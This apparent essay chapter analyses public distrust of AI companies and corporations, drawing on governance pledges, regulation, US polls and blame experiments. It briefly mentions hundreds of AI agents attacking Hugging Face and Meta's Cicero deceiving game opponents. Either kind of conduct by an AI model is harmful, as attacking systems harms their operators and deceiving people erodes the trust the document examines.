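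Anthropic has added another safeguard, an independent trust that can elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company, according to what Anthropic disclosed as it prepared to sell shares to the public in late 2026. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but the directors it chooses presumably could. The seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, so outside investors can't outvote them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If so, the structure protects Anthropic's purpose from investors much better than it protects the public from a mistake by the founders.

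Competition has already weakened Anthropic's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company rewrote this policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Its reasoning has some merit, because if one careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the public may be no safer. But if every developer reasons this way, none will pause first. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic similarly states in its filing that it will slow AI development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Still, competition doesn't always prevent a pause. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold after the attack on Hugging Face.

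An agreement among developers could solve this problem if it were binding. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it has four layers: each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and appoint a board committee to oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty, penalties or supervising agency. The companies also have no common auditor or testing method, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*.

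The study of corporate fraud suggests that auditors have a reason not to expose fraud at the companies that hire them. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 per cent of auditors at fraudulent companies who did not expose it. METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar weakness, because OpenAI had to approve the text.

Giving auditors stronger duties may help. In October 2002 the American accounting profession adopted a standard that gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, and the share of frauds they exposed then rose from 6 to 24 per cent. Dyck and colleagues think the rise is consistent with the standard having had an effect, though the collapse of Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had probably frightened auditors as well. This is some reason to prefer laws that require audits of AI developers, such as the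 one Illinois has passed, to voluntary promises. But the law would also have to protect auditors from losing work for reporting bad news.

The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. If the company thinks it has a one in ten chance of having to pay, the fine deters only violations that would earn it less than €150 million, and releasing a model ahead of a rival could easily be worth more than that. The Commission can also demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model. Doing so could cost the company much more than the fine, but it wouldn't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

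## What surveys show about distrust of corporations and of AI

In 2026, about two-thirds of Americans told pollsters that they had little or no confidence in technology leaders, and nearly half said they had very little or no confidence in big business. These figures depend heavily on how pollsters word the question, and few questions separate distrust of an AI system from distrust of the company that makes it.

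### Confidence, trust and concern

In *June Wave 1* (2026), Gallup asked 1,001 American adults by telephone how much confidence they had in each of 17 institutions: "a great deal, quite a lot, some, or very little". The share answering "a great deal" or "quite a lot" was 17 per cent for big business, 20 per cent for large technology companies and 67 per cent for small business.

In November, Pew Research Center asked how much confidence people had in various groups to act in the public's best interests. It counted people who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount". The results, reported in *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026), look much more favourable:

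| Gallup, June | Confident | Pew, November | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The military | 61% | The military | 75% |
| The police | 45% | Police officers | 71% |
| Organised religion | 33% | Religious leaders | 56% |
| Newspapers | 17% | Journalists | 52% |
| Big business | 17% | Business leaders | 38% |
| Large technology companies | 20% | Technology company leaders | 33% |
| Congress | 9% | Elected officials | 32% |

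Americans almost certainly did not become this much more trusting in five months. Much of the gap between the two polls probably comes from their answer choices. Gallup offers "some" as an answer, which 34 per cent chose for big business, but leaves it out of its confidence total. Including it would raise confidence in big business to 51 per cent and in large technology companies to 58 per cent. People may also think better of the police officers they meet than of the police as an institution. The two polls agree more closely on the ranking, with the military at the top and politicians at the bottom, though journalists fare far better relative to business in Pew's poll than newspapers do in Gallup's.

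Neither question quite measures distrust, because a person with very little confidence in a company may expect it to cheat her or may know nothing about it. Questions about concern measure distrust even less directly, since a translator could trust an AI system to translate perfectly and worry about losing work for that reason. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in June, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. In the same survey, 71 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

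Whether a poll finds a majority can also depend on whether it offers a middle answer. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives. Fifty-three per cent chose harm and 34 per cent chose good. In research with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of both. Fifty-two per cent chose that answer and 39 per cent said more harm. The questions differ in other ways too, since Gallup's was about society in general, but only the Quinnipiac poll supports the claim that most Americans think AI does more harm than good.

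Other pollsters asked about the pace of AI development and the conduct of AI companies. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger Pew survey from February. Some of the most recent results are among the mildest. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that opinion was almost evenly split in early October.

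| Poll | Date in 2026 | US adults asked | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February | 5,119 | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% not too much or none |
| Gallup | 1–15 June | 1,001 | Confidence in big business | 17% a great deal or quite a lot, 48% very little or none |
| Gallup | 1–15 June | 1,001 | Confidence in large technology companies | 20% a great deal or quite a lot, 41% very little or none |
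| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Ended 20 September | 1,277 | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worry that they have not |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | National sample | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some, 74% not so much or none |
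| Navigator Research | 1–5 October | National sample | Overall view of AI | 46% favourable, 45% unfavourable |
| AP-NORC, in Fortune | Published 8 October | National sample | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Pew, in *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* | 16–23 November | 1,754 | Confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's best interests | 33% a great deal or a fair amount, 67% little or none |

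Answers about the pace of AI seem less sensitive to wording. Gottfried and colleagues offered "not sure" as an option, which 16 per cent chose, but 63 per cent still said that AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same share as in the AP-NORC poll eight months later.

The Reuters/Ipsos poll also shows that people can worry about AI companies without thinking that AI is doing harm now. Only 39 per cent said AI was having a negative impact on society, so at least 34 per cent of those polled must worry that the companies aren't doing enough without having said that AI's impact is negative.

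### Machines, their users and their makers

People may understand a survey question about "AI" differently. In its February survey, Pew Research Center (2026) asked what kind of AI first came to mind. Twenty-nine per cent named chatbots and 8 per cent named robots or science fiction, while others thought of images, search engines or technology in general. Someone who dislikes fake videos and someone who fears a robot uprising may both say that AI is harmful.

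In its September poll, Quinnipiac asked people whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent chose the humans and 33 per cent the agents. In the first case, the AI system pursues its user's goal, against the interests of the victims. Only the second case involves an AI system that has a harmful goal of its own or does harm while pursuing another goal.

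The third of Americans who chose autonomous AI were picking the larger of two worries, so others may worry about it too. In the same sample, 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The question also had no answer that clearly covered companies. For example, if a travel site's assistant steers a customer towards an expensive flight to earn a commission, nobody has set out to harm humanity, and the assistant isn't acting on its own initiative.

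The same people answered Quinnipiac's question about the leaders of AI companies, in whom 45 per cent had no trust at all. Chiang's remark that fears about technology are really fears about capitalism suggests that the two kinds of distrust go together. The published totals can't settle this. If $a$ per cent of a sample give one answer and $b$ per cent give another, the percentage who give both lies somewhere in this range:

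$$\max(0,\; a+b-100) \;\le\; \text{both} \;\le\; \min(a,b)$$

Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of adults distrust AI leaders and 33 per cent worry more about autonomous agents, so anywhere from 7 to 33 per cent could hold both views. If the figure is 7 per cent, most of those who worry more about autonomous agents trust AI leaders, and if it is 33 per cent, none of them do. Quinnipiac could narrow the range by publishing how the same people answered both questions.

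In the spring, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how much they trusted AI to make ethical and unbiased decisions. Sixty-four per cent had little or no trust in it to make ethical decisions, and 56 per cent had little or no trust in it to make unbiased ones. This comes closer to asking whether AI systems have the right goals, but some respondents may think a machine can't understand ethics, and so expect it to make mistakes rather than work against them.

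People's openness to AI also depends on the task. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that, of the tasks in its survey, people were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to AI deciding on health insurance claims. A company that uses AI to decide claims saves money when it refuses one, while a hospital gains little from a bad translation. People may have had that conflict of interest in mind, or they may just as well have thought that a wrongly refused claim would harm them more than a clumsy translation.

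### Asking whose interests come first

Pollsters ask more often whether AI is harmful, fast or worrying than whom it serves. The November question about technology leaders is an exception. Only 4 per cent of people had a great deal of confidence that these leaders would act in the public's best interests, and 22 per cent had none. Johnson (2026) similarly writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to make decisions in society's best interests.

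In Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026), technology leaders scored 33 per cent and elected officials 32 per cent, which is no real difference in a sample of this size. The report nonetheless describes the figure for technology leaders as lower than for the other groups in the survey. Business leaders scored 38 per cent, but Pew asked about them in a separate version of the questionnaire, so that figure comes from different people. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 2.6 points, which makes the margin on the difference about 3.7 points, so the five-point gap between business and technology leaders is probably real but may be small.

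The public rates elected officials, who seek votes rather than profit, as poorly as the people who run technology companies. This makes the answers harder to interpret as a judgment on the pursuit of profit. The result fits Wiener's version of the comparison, which included governments, better than later versions that blamed profit. It would also make sense if the public simply thinks badly of anyone powerful.

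Gallup's figures for small business raise the same doubt. A family bakery needs profit at least as much as a supermarket chain does, yet 67 per cent of Americans have confidence in small business and 17 per cent in big business. People who objected to profit itself should object to both. The gap may have other causes, such as the power of large companies or their distance from their customers, so low confidence in corporations is not enough to support step 5.

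None of these questions is about whose interests an AI system serves. A pollster could ask whether a chatbot that recommends a hotel is mainly trying to help the user, its developer or an advertiser. When Quinnipiac published its September results, Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at the university's business school, said that Americans "are not convinced AI's advances are in their interests". That is a reasonable guess from the answers about harm and trust, but none of the published questions covered it.

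### Low confidence in almost everything

Confidence in big business fell from 30 per cent in 1998 to 17 per cent in 2026, but confidence in most other American institutions fell too. Gallup has rated 14 institutions every year since 1993, and the average of its published figures for them fell from 41 per cent to 27 per cent over the same period. Big business was 11 points below the average in 1998 and is 10 points below it now, so its decline was close to the average decline for institutions such as churches, courts, schools and newspapers. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* attributes the general decline partly to recessions and political polarisation, and partly to separate causes such as clergy abuse scandals and the Iraq War.

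When Gallup first asked about large technology companies in 2020, 32 per cent of people had confidence in them.

| Year | Large technology companies | Big business | Average of 14 institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | 19% | 36% |
| 2022 | 26% | 14% | 27% |
| 2024 | 27% | 16% | 28% |
| 2025 | 24% | 15% | 28% |
| 2026 | 20% | 17% | 27% |

Up to 2022, confidence in technology companies fell along with confidence in other institutions. Since then, the average across institutions has barely moved and confidence in big business has risen slightly, while technology companies have lost another six points. The share of people with very little or no confidence in them rose from 32 to 41 per cent in a single year, and Gallup found no similar rise for any other institution in 2026. General distrust can't explain that, so something about technology companies in particular must have changed people's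 minds. But Gallup didn't mention AI in its question, and people might equally have been thinking of social media, prices or the companies' politics.

### Party and age

Republicans are more confident than Democrats in every kind of business that Gallup asked about, and older people are more confident than younger ones:

| Confidence in | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55 and over |
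|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small business | 79% | 62% | 65% | 58% | 71% |
| Large technology companies | 29% | 19% | 13% | 16% | 23% |
| Big business | 31% | 16% | 8% | 12% | 22% |

Each of these groups contains only a few hundred people, so gaps of a few points mean little. Among Democrats, 65 per cent have confidence in small business and 8 per cent in big business. That 57-point gap is far larger than any between the parties.

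Some party differences depend on who holds power. In 2024, under President Biden, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under President Trump, the figures were 61 per cent of Republicans and 74 per cent of Democrats. Since the gap reversed when the president changed, these answers partly reflect people's views of the president.

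Democrats and Republicans also diverged in their answers about AI companies over the same period. In both years, 59 per cent of all adults were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, but the share rose from 59 to 65 per cent among Democrats and fell from 60 to 53 per cent among Republicans. One possible reason is that technology executives became more closely associated with Trump, but Gottfried and colleagues did not test any explanation.

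The parties now differ on most questions about AI risk. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans consider the risks very serious. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. But most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control.

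Younger adults are warier of AI than older ones. In February, 48 per cent of those under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 50 and over. Yet adults under 50 were twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, so younger adults' wariness is hard to attribute to ignorance of the products.

### Using AI without trusting it

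The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in February 2026, although Pew changed its question wording in between. About a quarter of adults use one every day. Confidence in the companies that make AI did not change as use grew, which suggests that using chatbots does not make people trust those companies more.

The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* presents a similar gap as a contradiction. In a Quinnipiac poll published in March, 51 per cent of 1,397 adults used AI for research, up from 37 per cent, while 21 per cent trusted the results. If both figures are shares of all adults, at least 30 per cent use AI for research without trusting the results. This can be reasonable, since someone can ask a chatbot for a list of articles and then read them, or for a recipe where a mistake would only spoil a meal.

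Three in ten adults told Gottfried and colleagues that using chatbots makes them more productive, and 5 per cent said it makes them less productive. Since half of adults don't use chatbots, about six in ten users say they are more productive. Few people saw any effect on their happiness or relationships, and 71 per cent of all adults thought that more AI would make their personal information less secure. More people expected AI to harm society (40 per cent) than to harm them personally (31 per cent).

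Using AI doesn't necessarily show that people trust it. Distrust does discourage some people from using chatbots. Pew Research Center's *How Americans followed the 2026 midterm results* reports that 76 per cent of adults who don't use them gave distrust of their accuracy as at least a minor reason. But people don't always choose to use AI. Sixty per cent of adults read the AI summaries that appear unrequested at the top of search results, and some employers expect their staff to use chatbots. People may also keep using a product only because they expect it to do them more good than harm. Their use doesn't show whether they expect it to harm others, and much of the harm that Americans expect from AI is to society.

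### Other countries

All the polls above are American, and Americans are unusually wary of AI. Around the end of 2024, researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, and 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems. The figure was 57 per cent in emerging economies and 39 per cent in advanced ones. In a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States.

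These gaps are too large to be sampling error, but hard to interpret. The same companies' models are available in many of these countries, so people with very different levels of trust often judge similar systems. People in a fast-growing economy may expect new technology to make them richer because it recently has. Online surveys in poorer countries reach mostly city dwellers and the well educated. In China, people may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, so they can't show whether those incidents changed opinion outside the United States.

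### Who pays and who answers

Most of the American figures come from organisations without an obvious stake in the answers. Pew takes no position on policy and is funded mainly by its parent organisation, the Pew Charitable Trusts. Universities or news organisations sponsored several of the other polls. Campaign groups also commission polls, and the wording of those deserves more attention. Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reports that half of Americans think it very likely that such AI will cause significant harm to humanity if developed "without proper safeguards". Even an optimist could agree, because the statement covers only AI whose developers have failed to take precautions.

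In March, Just Capital, an organisation that rates companies on their conduct, asked people to rank AI issues by priority instead of giving an overall opinion. In *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI*, it concludes that public support is conditional rather than absent. That may be right, but people asked what companies should do first tend to name conditions, whether or not they would support AI once companies met them. If a developer such as Anthropic surveys its own users, the sample is biased in the company's favour, because people who distrust a company are less likely to be its customers.

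Even careful pollsters hear from few of the people they approach. Pew posts invitations to a random sample of addresses and surveys those who join its panel. In one wave of November 2026, 89 per cent of the panel members contacted took part, but the response rate was 3 per cent after counting everyone who had ignored the original invitation or later dropped out, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026). Pollsters correct for differences in characteristics such as age and education, but those corrections may not remove differences in trust between people who respond and people who don't.

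A small difference in willingness to answer could distort survey results. Suppose that 70 per cent of the public distrusts technology leaders, and that 2.8 per cent of those people answer a survey, compared with 3.5 per cent of everyone else. The overall response rate is still about 3 per cent, but only 65 per cent of respondents express distrust. That error is about twice the 2.6-point margin Pew gives for its question about technology leaders, which covers only random sampling error. If people who distrust institutions also distrust pollsters, these surveys understate distrust.

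## What people hold against corporations and AI

According to step 5, people distrust corporations and AI systems because these pursue goals that differ from what is good for people. Polls are a poor test of this because someone with little confidence in a company may be thinking of its goals, its size or its latest price rise. Researchers can test it better with experiments that change one of these at a time and measure whether opinions change too. So far, the experiments support step 5 much more strongly for corporations than for AI.

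### Profit as a sign of harm

*Anti-Profit Beliefs* (Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron, 2017) reports seven studies in which Americans tended to see business profit as necessarily in conflict with the good of society. The first two studies dealt with real companies and industries. In *The Psychology of People Against Profit*, the economist Bryan Caplan gives figures from an earlier version of the paper, in which participants rated the profits of 40 large US companies and their value to society. The more profitable people thought a company was, the less valuable they thought it was to society (a correlation of −0.62, where −1 is the strongest possible negative correlation). The companies' actual profits correlated almost as strongly with these ratings of social value (−0.57).

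Thirty per cent of participants went against the pattern and tended to rate the more profitable companies as more valuable, but only 9 per cent did so when they rated whole industries.

These correlations don't show that people object to profit itself. High interest rates, for example, could make a credit card company both profitable and unpopular. So in the third study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues described imaginary organisations and changed only whether each was for-profit or non-profit. In the earlier version of the paper, one organisation collected donated blood plasma and sold it to hospitals, and another lent small sums to poor people at high interest. People thought the organisations did more harm when they were described as for-profit, even though the activities were identical.

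This is good evidence that people respond to a company's goal. Participants may have filled in what the description left out, for example by guessing that a company seeking to profit from plasma would take less care of its donors. That would still fit step 5, because participants would be using the goal to predict how the company will behave.

In the fourth study reported in Rotterdam School of Management's *Why people distrust companies that make profit* (2018), participants imagined themselves as chief executives. Most believed that business practices more harmful to society would increase their company's profits in the long run.

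In the last three studies, researchers tried to change people's minds. Participants became less suspicious after reminders that customers can choose between competing companies and warn each other about bad ones, and after being told that companies learn from their profits which products people value. Prompts to think about the short run made no difference. *We have an ingrained anti-profit bias* (Jarrett, 2017) reports that people who received no reminder judged for-profit companies the same way as people who were encouraged to assume that customers had few choices and no information about companies' reputations.

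People therefore seem to treat market power and hidden information as the normal state of business. This assumption is roughly right for the lysine cartel but wrong for a bakery in a busy town. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call people's stereotypes of profit-seeking companies excessively negative, but a reminder that softens an opinion doesn't show that the softer opinion is more accurate. They also found that expert assessments of the companies in their first study showed the opposite pattern from the public's ratings. According to Jarrett, more profitable companies tend to contribute more through things like environmental responsibility and philanthropy. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a profitable company has more money to give away.

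The results generally held regardless of people's politics or knowledge of economics, but all the participants were American. Two of the three researchers later reviewed the wider field in *Lay economic reasoning* (Bhattacharjee and Dana, 2024) and wrote that little is known about how consumers understand markets.

### Company size and stated aims

In *Profit-Fueled Corporate Cynicism*, Barcellos and Emett (2025) study corporate cynicism, which they define as the belief that corporations and their leaders are ultimately driven by self-interest and will exploit others regardless of ethics or law. This attitude is stronger than distrust. Someone who expects her bank to lose her records through carelessness distrusts it but isn't cynical about it. Besides a national survey, they ran several experiments with samples of about 300 American adults. They measured cynicism as a person's average answer,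 on a scale from 1 to 5, to four questions, such as whether companies would take advantage of you if they got the chance.

In one experiment, some people answered questions about large companies with thousands of employees, and others about small ones with no more than 50. Average cynicism was 3.72 for large companies and 2.02 for small ones. People also rated profit as a stronger motive for large companies (5.70 out of 7) than for small ones (3.74).

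This may explain Gallup's finding that Americans have far more confidence in small business than in big business. People apparently don't think small companies pursue profit as hard, so the gap could be consistent with an objection to profit-seeking if people object to how hard a company pursues profit.

Barcellos and Emett also estimated how much of the difference in cynicism was due to the perceived profit motive. Moving from small to large companies raised the perceived motive by 1.96 points. Among people judging companies of the same size, each extra point of perceived motive went with 0.66 points more cynicism. The total difference of 1.70 points then splits into two parts:

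$$1.70 \approx (1.96 \times 0.66) + 0.41$$

The part in brackets is 1.29, about three-quarters of the total. The remaining 0.41 could reflect anything else about large companies, such as their power or their distance from customers.

The estimate of three-quarters is probably too high. One of the four questions about motive asked whether companies' practices "reflect a strong desire for profit at the expense of others". Anyone who thinks companies exploit people will agree, so the questions about motive partly measure cynicism. Barcellos and Emett also acknowledge that the cause could run the other way, with cynical people assuming that companies care only about profit.

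Their next two experiments address that problem by varying what companies say about their aims. Participants read quotations from executives at three companies. In one version, the executives said they worked only for shareholders and devoted all their resources to increasing profits. In the other, they said they also worked for employees, customers, communities and the environment. In the first of these experiments, participants first watched a video that presented profit as either coming at someone else's expense or benefiting other groups too. In the second, they judged the companies either as investors or from their own point of view.

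| Average cynicism (1 to 5) | Executives work only for shareholders | Executives have wider aims |
|---|---|---|
| After a video presenting profit as someone else's loss | 3.99 | 2.88 |
| After a video presenting profit as a shared gain | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| Judging from their own point of view | 3.73 | 2.70 |
| Judging as investors | 3.29 | 2.52 |

The executives' statements made a large difference in every row. The video about shared gains didn't make people less cynical about companies that worked only for shareholders, but taking an investor's point of view reduced that cynicism by 0.44 points. Taking that view had no clear effect on opinions of the other companies. However, the difference between the two effects wasn't statistically significant, so this doesn't show that thinking like an investor makes people more forgiving of profit-seeking in particular. Wider aims also reduced cynicism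 among conservatives, from 3.23 to 2.75, though the reduction wasn't statistically significant among the most conservative quarter of participants.

These experiments didn't include companies whose executives said nothing about their aims, so we can't tell how much the generous statements reduced cynicism and how much the blunt ones increased it. One executive said, "I do not work for anyone else," which might put off even people who think companies should maximise profit.

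A bigger problem for step 5 is that the participants knew only what the executives had said. If a company can reduce cynicism by changing only its public statements, people are responding to its stated goal, which may differ from its actual goal. In ordinary life, people also learn from scandals, prices and their own dealings with a company, so they might give less weight to kind words from an executive.

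In another experiment, Barcellos and Emett varied the description of who benefits from companies' profits, rather than of companies' aims. Some people read an article explaining that most Americans own shares and gain when companies do well. Others read that the richest 10 per cent own most of the shares and gain the most. Both articles were accurate. Average cynicism was 3.50 after the first and 3.83 after the second, a much smaller difference than the executives' statements produced. Some of what people hold against corporations therefore seems to concern how profits are shared rather than how companies make them.

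Barcellos and Emett found that making people feel less in control of their lives had no detectable effect on their cynicism about companies, and neither did threatening their self-worth by drawing attention to their lack of financial success. These experiments could have missed small effects, but they are evidence against the idea that cynicism about companies is mainly a way of coping with personal frustration.

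### Planning without feeling

Corporations and AI systems might also disturb people because neither seems to feel anything. A corporation is legally a person, but *Corporate Insecthood* (Strohminger and Jordan, 2022) found that people grant corporations about as much personhood as they grant insects.

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, compared a corporation directly with AI systems. In a study whose methods they had registered in advance, 975 Americans rated a random 13 of 26 entities, which included 14 AI systems, several animals, a rock and a corporation. They scored each one from 0 to 100 on its ability to plan and control itself, its capacity for pain and pleasure, its moral responsibility, and the moral concern it deserved. The researchers summarised the results like this:

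| | Planning and self-control | Pain and pleasure | Moral responsibility | Moral concern deserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inanimate objects | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| AI systems | Low to moderate | Very low to low | Low to moderate | Low |
| Corporation | High | Low | Very high | Moderate |
| Humans | Moderate to very high | Very high | Moderate to very high | Very high |

In a study by Ladak and colleagues, people saw both corporations and AI systems as better at planning than at feeling, but they rated the corporation far above every AI system on planning and responsibility. The AI systems included ChatGPT, the voice assistant Siri and a Roomba vacuum cleaner. The researchers suggest that people may come to see AI systems more like corporations as the technology advances. People who have since read about hundreds of AI agents attacking Hugging Face might rate such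 agents higher on planning.

Someone who rated an AI system 10 points higher for feeling typically rated it 2.6 points higher for responsibility. These ratings don't show that a lack of feeling makes people think worse of an AI system, because responsibility is different from distrust. People might hold a surgeon fully responsible for her work and trust her completely, yet distrust a machine because nobody can hold it accountable for a mistake.

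People didn't assign responsibility simply according to how well they thought a system could plan. Cicero, a Meta program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy and sometimes deceives its opponents, scored highest of the AI systems for planning (39), but scored higher than only two of them for responsibility. A self-driving Tesla scored highest for responsibility (55). Ladak and colleagues think this may be because a car can kill someone, while Cicero only plays a board game. How well people thought AI systems could plan and feel explained just 11 per cent of the variation in how responsible they thought the systems were.

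Unfamiliarity doesn't explain much here either. People's familiarity with AI had no significant relationship with how responsible they thought AI systems were, after the researchers controlled for how much people thought the systems could plan and feel.

Other experiments suggest that people object to AI partly because they doubt its ability to think. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) describe earlier work by Bigman and Gray, in which people considered artificial agents less able than a human committee to communicate, plan and think things through. This helped explain why people found it less acceptable for machines to make moral decisions. This objection is mainly to competence and would apply even to a machine with perfectly benevolent goals. Stuart and Kneer also describe a study in which people blamed a robot more when it seemed to have failed for lack of effort than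 for lack of ability. People can therefore separate a machine's motives from its competence, at least when the story makes the difference obvious.

### The same risk taken by a person, a company and a robot

Stuart and Kneer's own experiment directly compared a corporation with an AI system. Its 513 American participants read about a farming company called Shill & Co., where Jarvis managed the potato fields. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company called Jarvis Ltd. or a robot with artificial intelligence that could make its own decisions. Jarvis used a new fertiliser to increase the harvest, but the fertiliser polluted the groundwater, which Jarvis either knew or didn't know. In some versions, a dry season left the water badly polluted and many people became ill. In others, heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered.

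This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions of the story, and each participant read one. They rated how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it to happen. To measure how much each change to the story mattered, the researchers calculated

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{effect}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

where $SS_{\text{effect}}$ is the variation in the ratings due to that change and $SS_{\text{error}}$ is the variation that nothing in the story explains. A value of 0 means that the change made no difference.

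| What changed in the story | Effect on wrongness | Effect on blame |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution | 0.189 | 0.219 |
| Whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot | 0.001 | 0.038 |
| Whether anyone became ill | 0.018 | 0.002 |

Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered far more to people's judgments than whether Jarvis was a company, an employee or a robot. People thought the action was about equally wrong in all three cases. They blamed the company about as much as the employee, and the robot somewhat less. Their ratings of what Jarvis knew and wanted were also broadly similar for all three, and on average they didn't think any of them wanted to pollute the water.

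People might have meant only that the robot "knew" in a loose sense, the way someone might say a thermostat knows the room is cold. To test this, Stuart and Kneer asked participants how far they agreed with more cautious descriptions, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution. Participants did not favour the cautious wording more for the robot than for the employee or the company.

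People blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after a real disaster people want to hold a human responsible, so they avoid letting the robot take the blame. The statistical evidence for this reversal is weak. Even when the robot knew about the pollution, a difference that large would appear by chance nearly one time in twenty if the harm had no effect on blame. By contrast, in a study of car accidents that Stuart and Kneer cite, people blamed an AI driver more than a human one, especially when the harm was severe. The farming story may have made the robot easier to excuse by mentioning Shill & Co., which people could blame instead.

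The experiment suggests that people judge a corporation and an AI system by similar standards when both have the same aim and the same knowledge. This supports the comparison on which the whole argument rests. It gives less support to step 5, because Jarvis's goal was always a bigger harvest, so the experiment can't show whether a different goal would have changed anyone's opinion. The experiment also measured blame for a past event, while distrust is about what someone expects to happen. Participants took part before ChatGPT existed, when few of them could have talked to a capable AI system.

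### When the AI takes the blame

A company that deploys an AI system may receive less blame if people blame the system. Stuart and Kneer report that in earlier research, the more people blamed an AI system, the less they blamed its owners, users or designers. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) found that people blamed an AI system more when it seemed to have a human-like mind. They then gave the company a smaller share if they had to divide the blame between the parties, but blamed it just as much if they rated each party separately.

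When people divide a fixed amount of blame, a smaller share for the company is weak evidence that they have forgiven it. Suppose people have 100 points of blame and give 20 to the AI system and 80 to everyone else. If a human-like AI gets 35 points, the others must get 65, even if nobody thinks better of them. The smaller share could still matter in practice, because politicians and journalists have limited time and may spend it on the AI.

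Companies also choose how human their products seem. A developer may give its chatbot a name and a personality because customers like it, but the same choice might later help protect the company's reputation. Ladak and colleagues recommend that designers avoid making AI systems seem too human where the systems could do serious harm. In their study, however, people held the corporation far more responsible than any AI system, so companies are unlikely to escape all responsibility by blaming the software.

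### Motive, competence and control

These experiments show fairly clearly how perceived motive affects people's views of corporations. People expect more harm from an organisation that seeks profit, and they become less cynical when its executives state wider aims. Size matters too, partly because people associate larger organisations with a stronger desire for profit. None of the experiments tests whether people distrust an AI system more when its goal diverges from their interests, so the central claim of step 5 is still a guess for AI.

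The evidence on perceived competence mostly concerns AI, and the experiments on corporations provide little. People doubt that machines can think moral decisions through, and Pew found that many people who avoid chatbots distrust their accuracy. Such doubts can make people distrust AI even if they don't suspect its goals.

The role of control in public distrust is harder to determine. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people think better of profit-seeking companies after being reminded that customers can leave, so part of the distrust of companies reflects a belief that they face few checks. None of the AI studies tested a similar reminder, such as that a developer can monitor an AI system or switch it off. Quinnipiac's question about autonomous agents doesn't show whether better controls would reassure people who worry about these agents.

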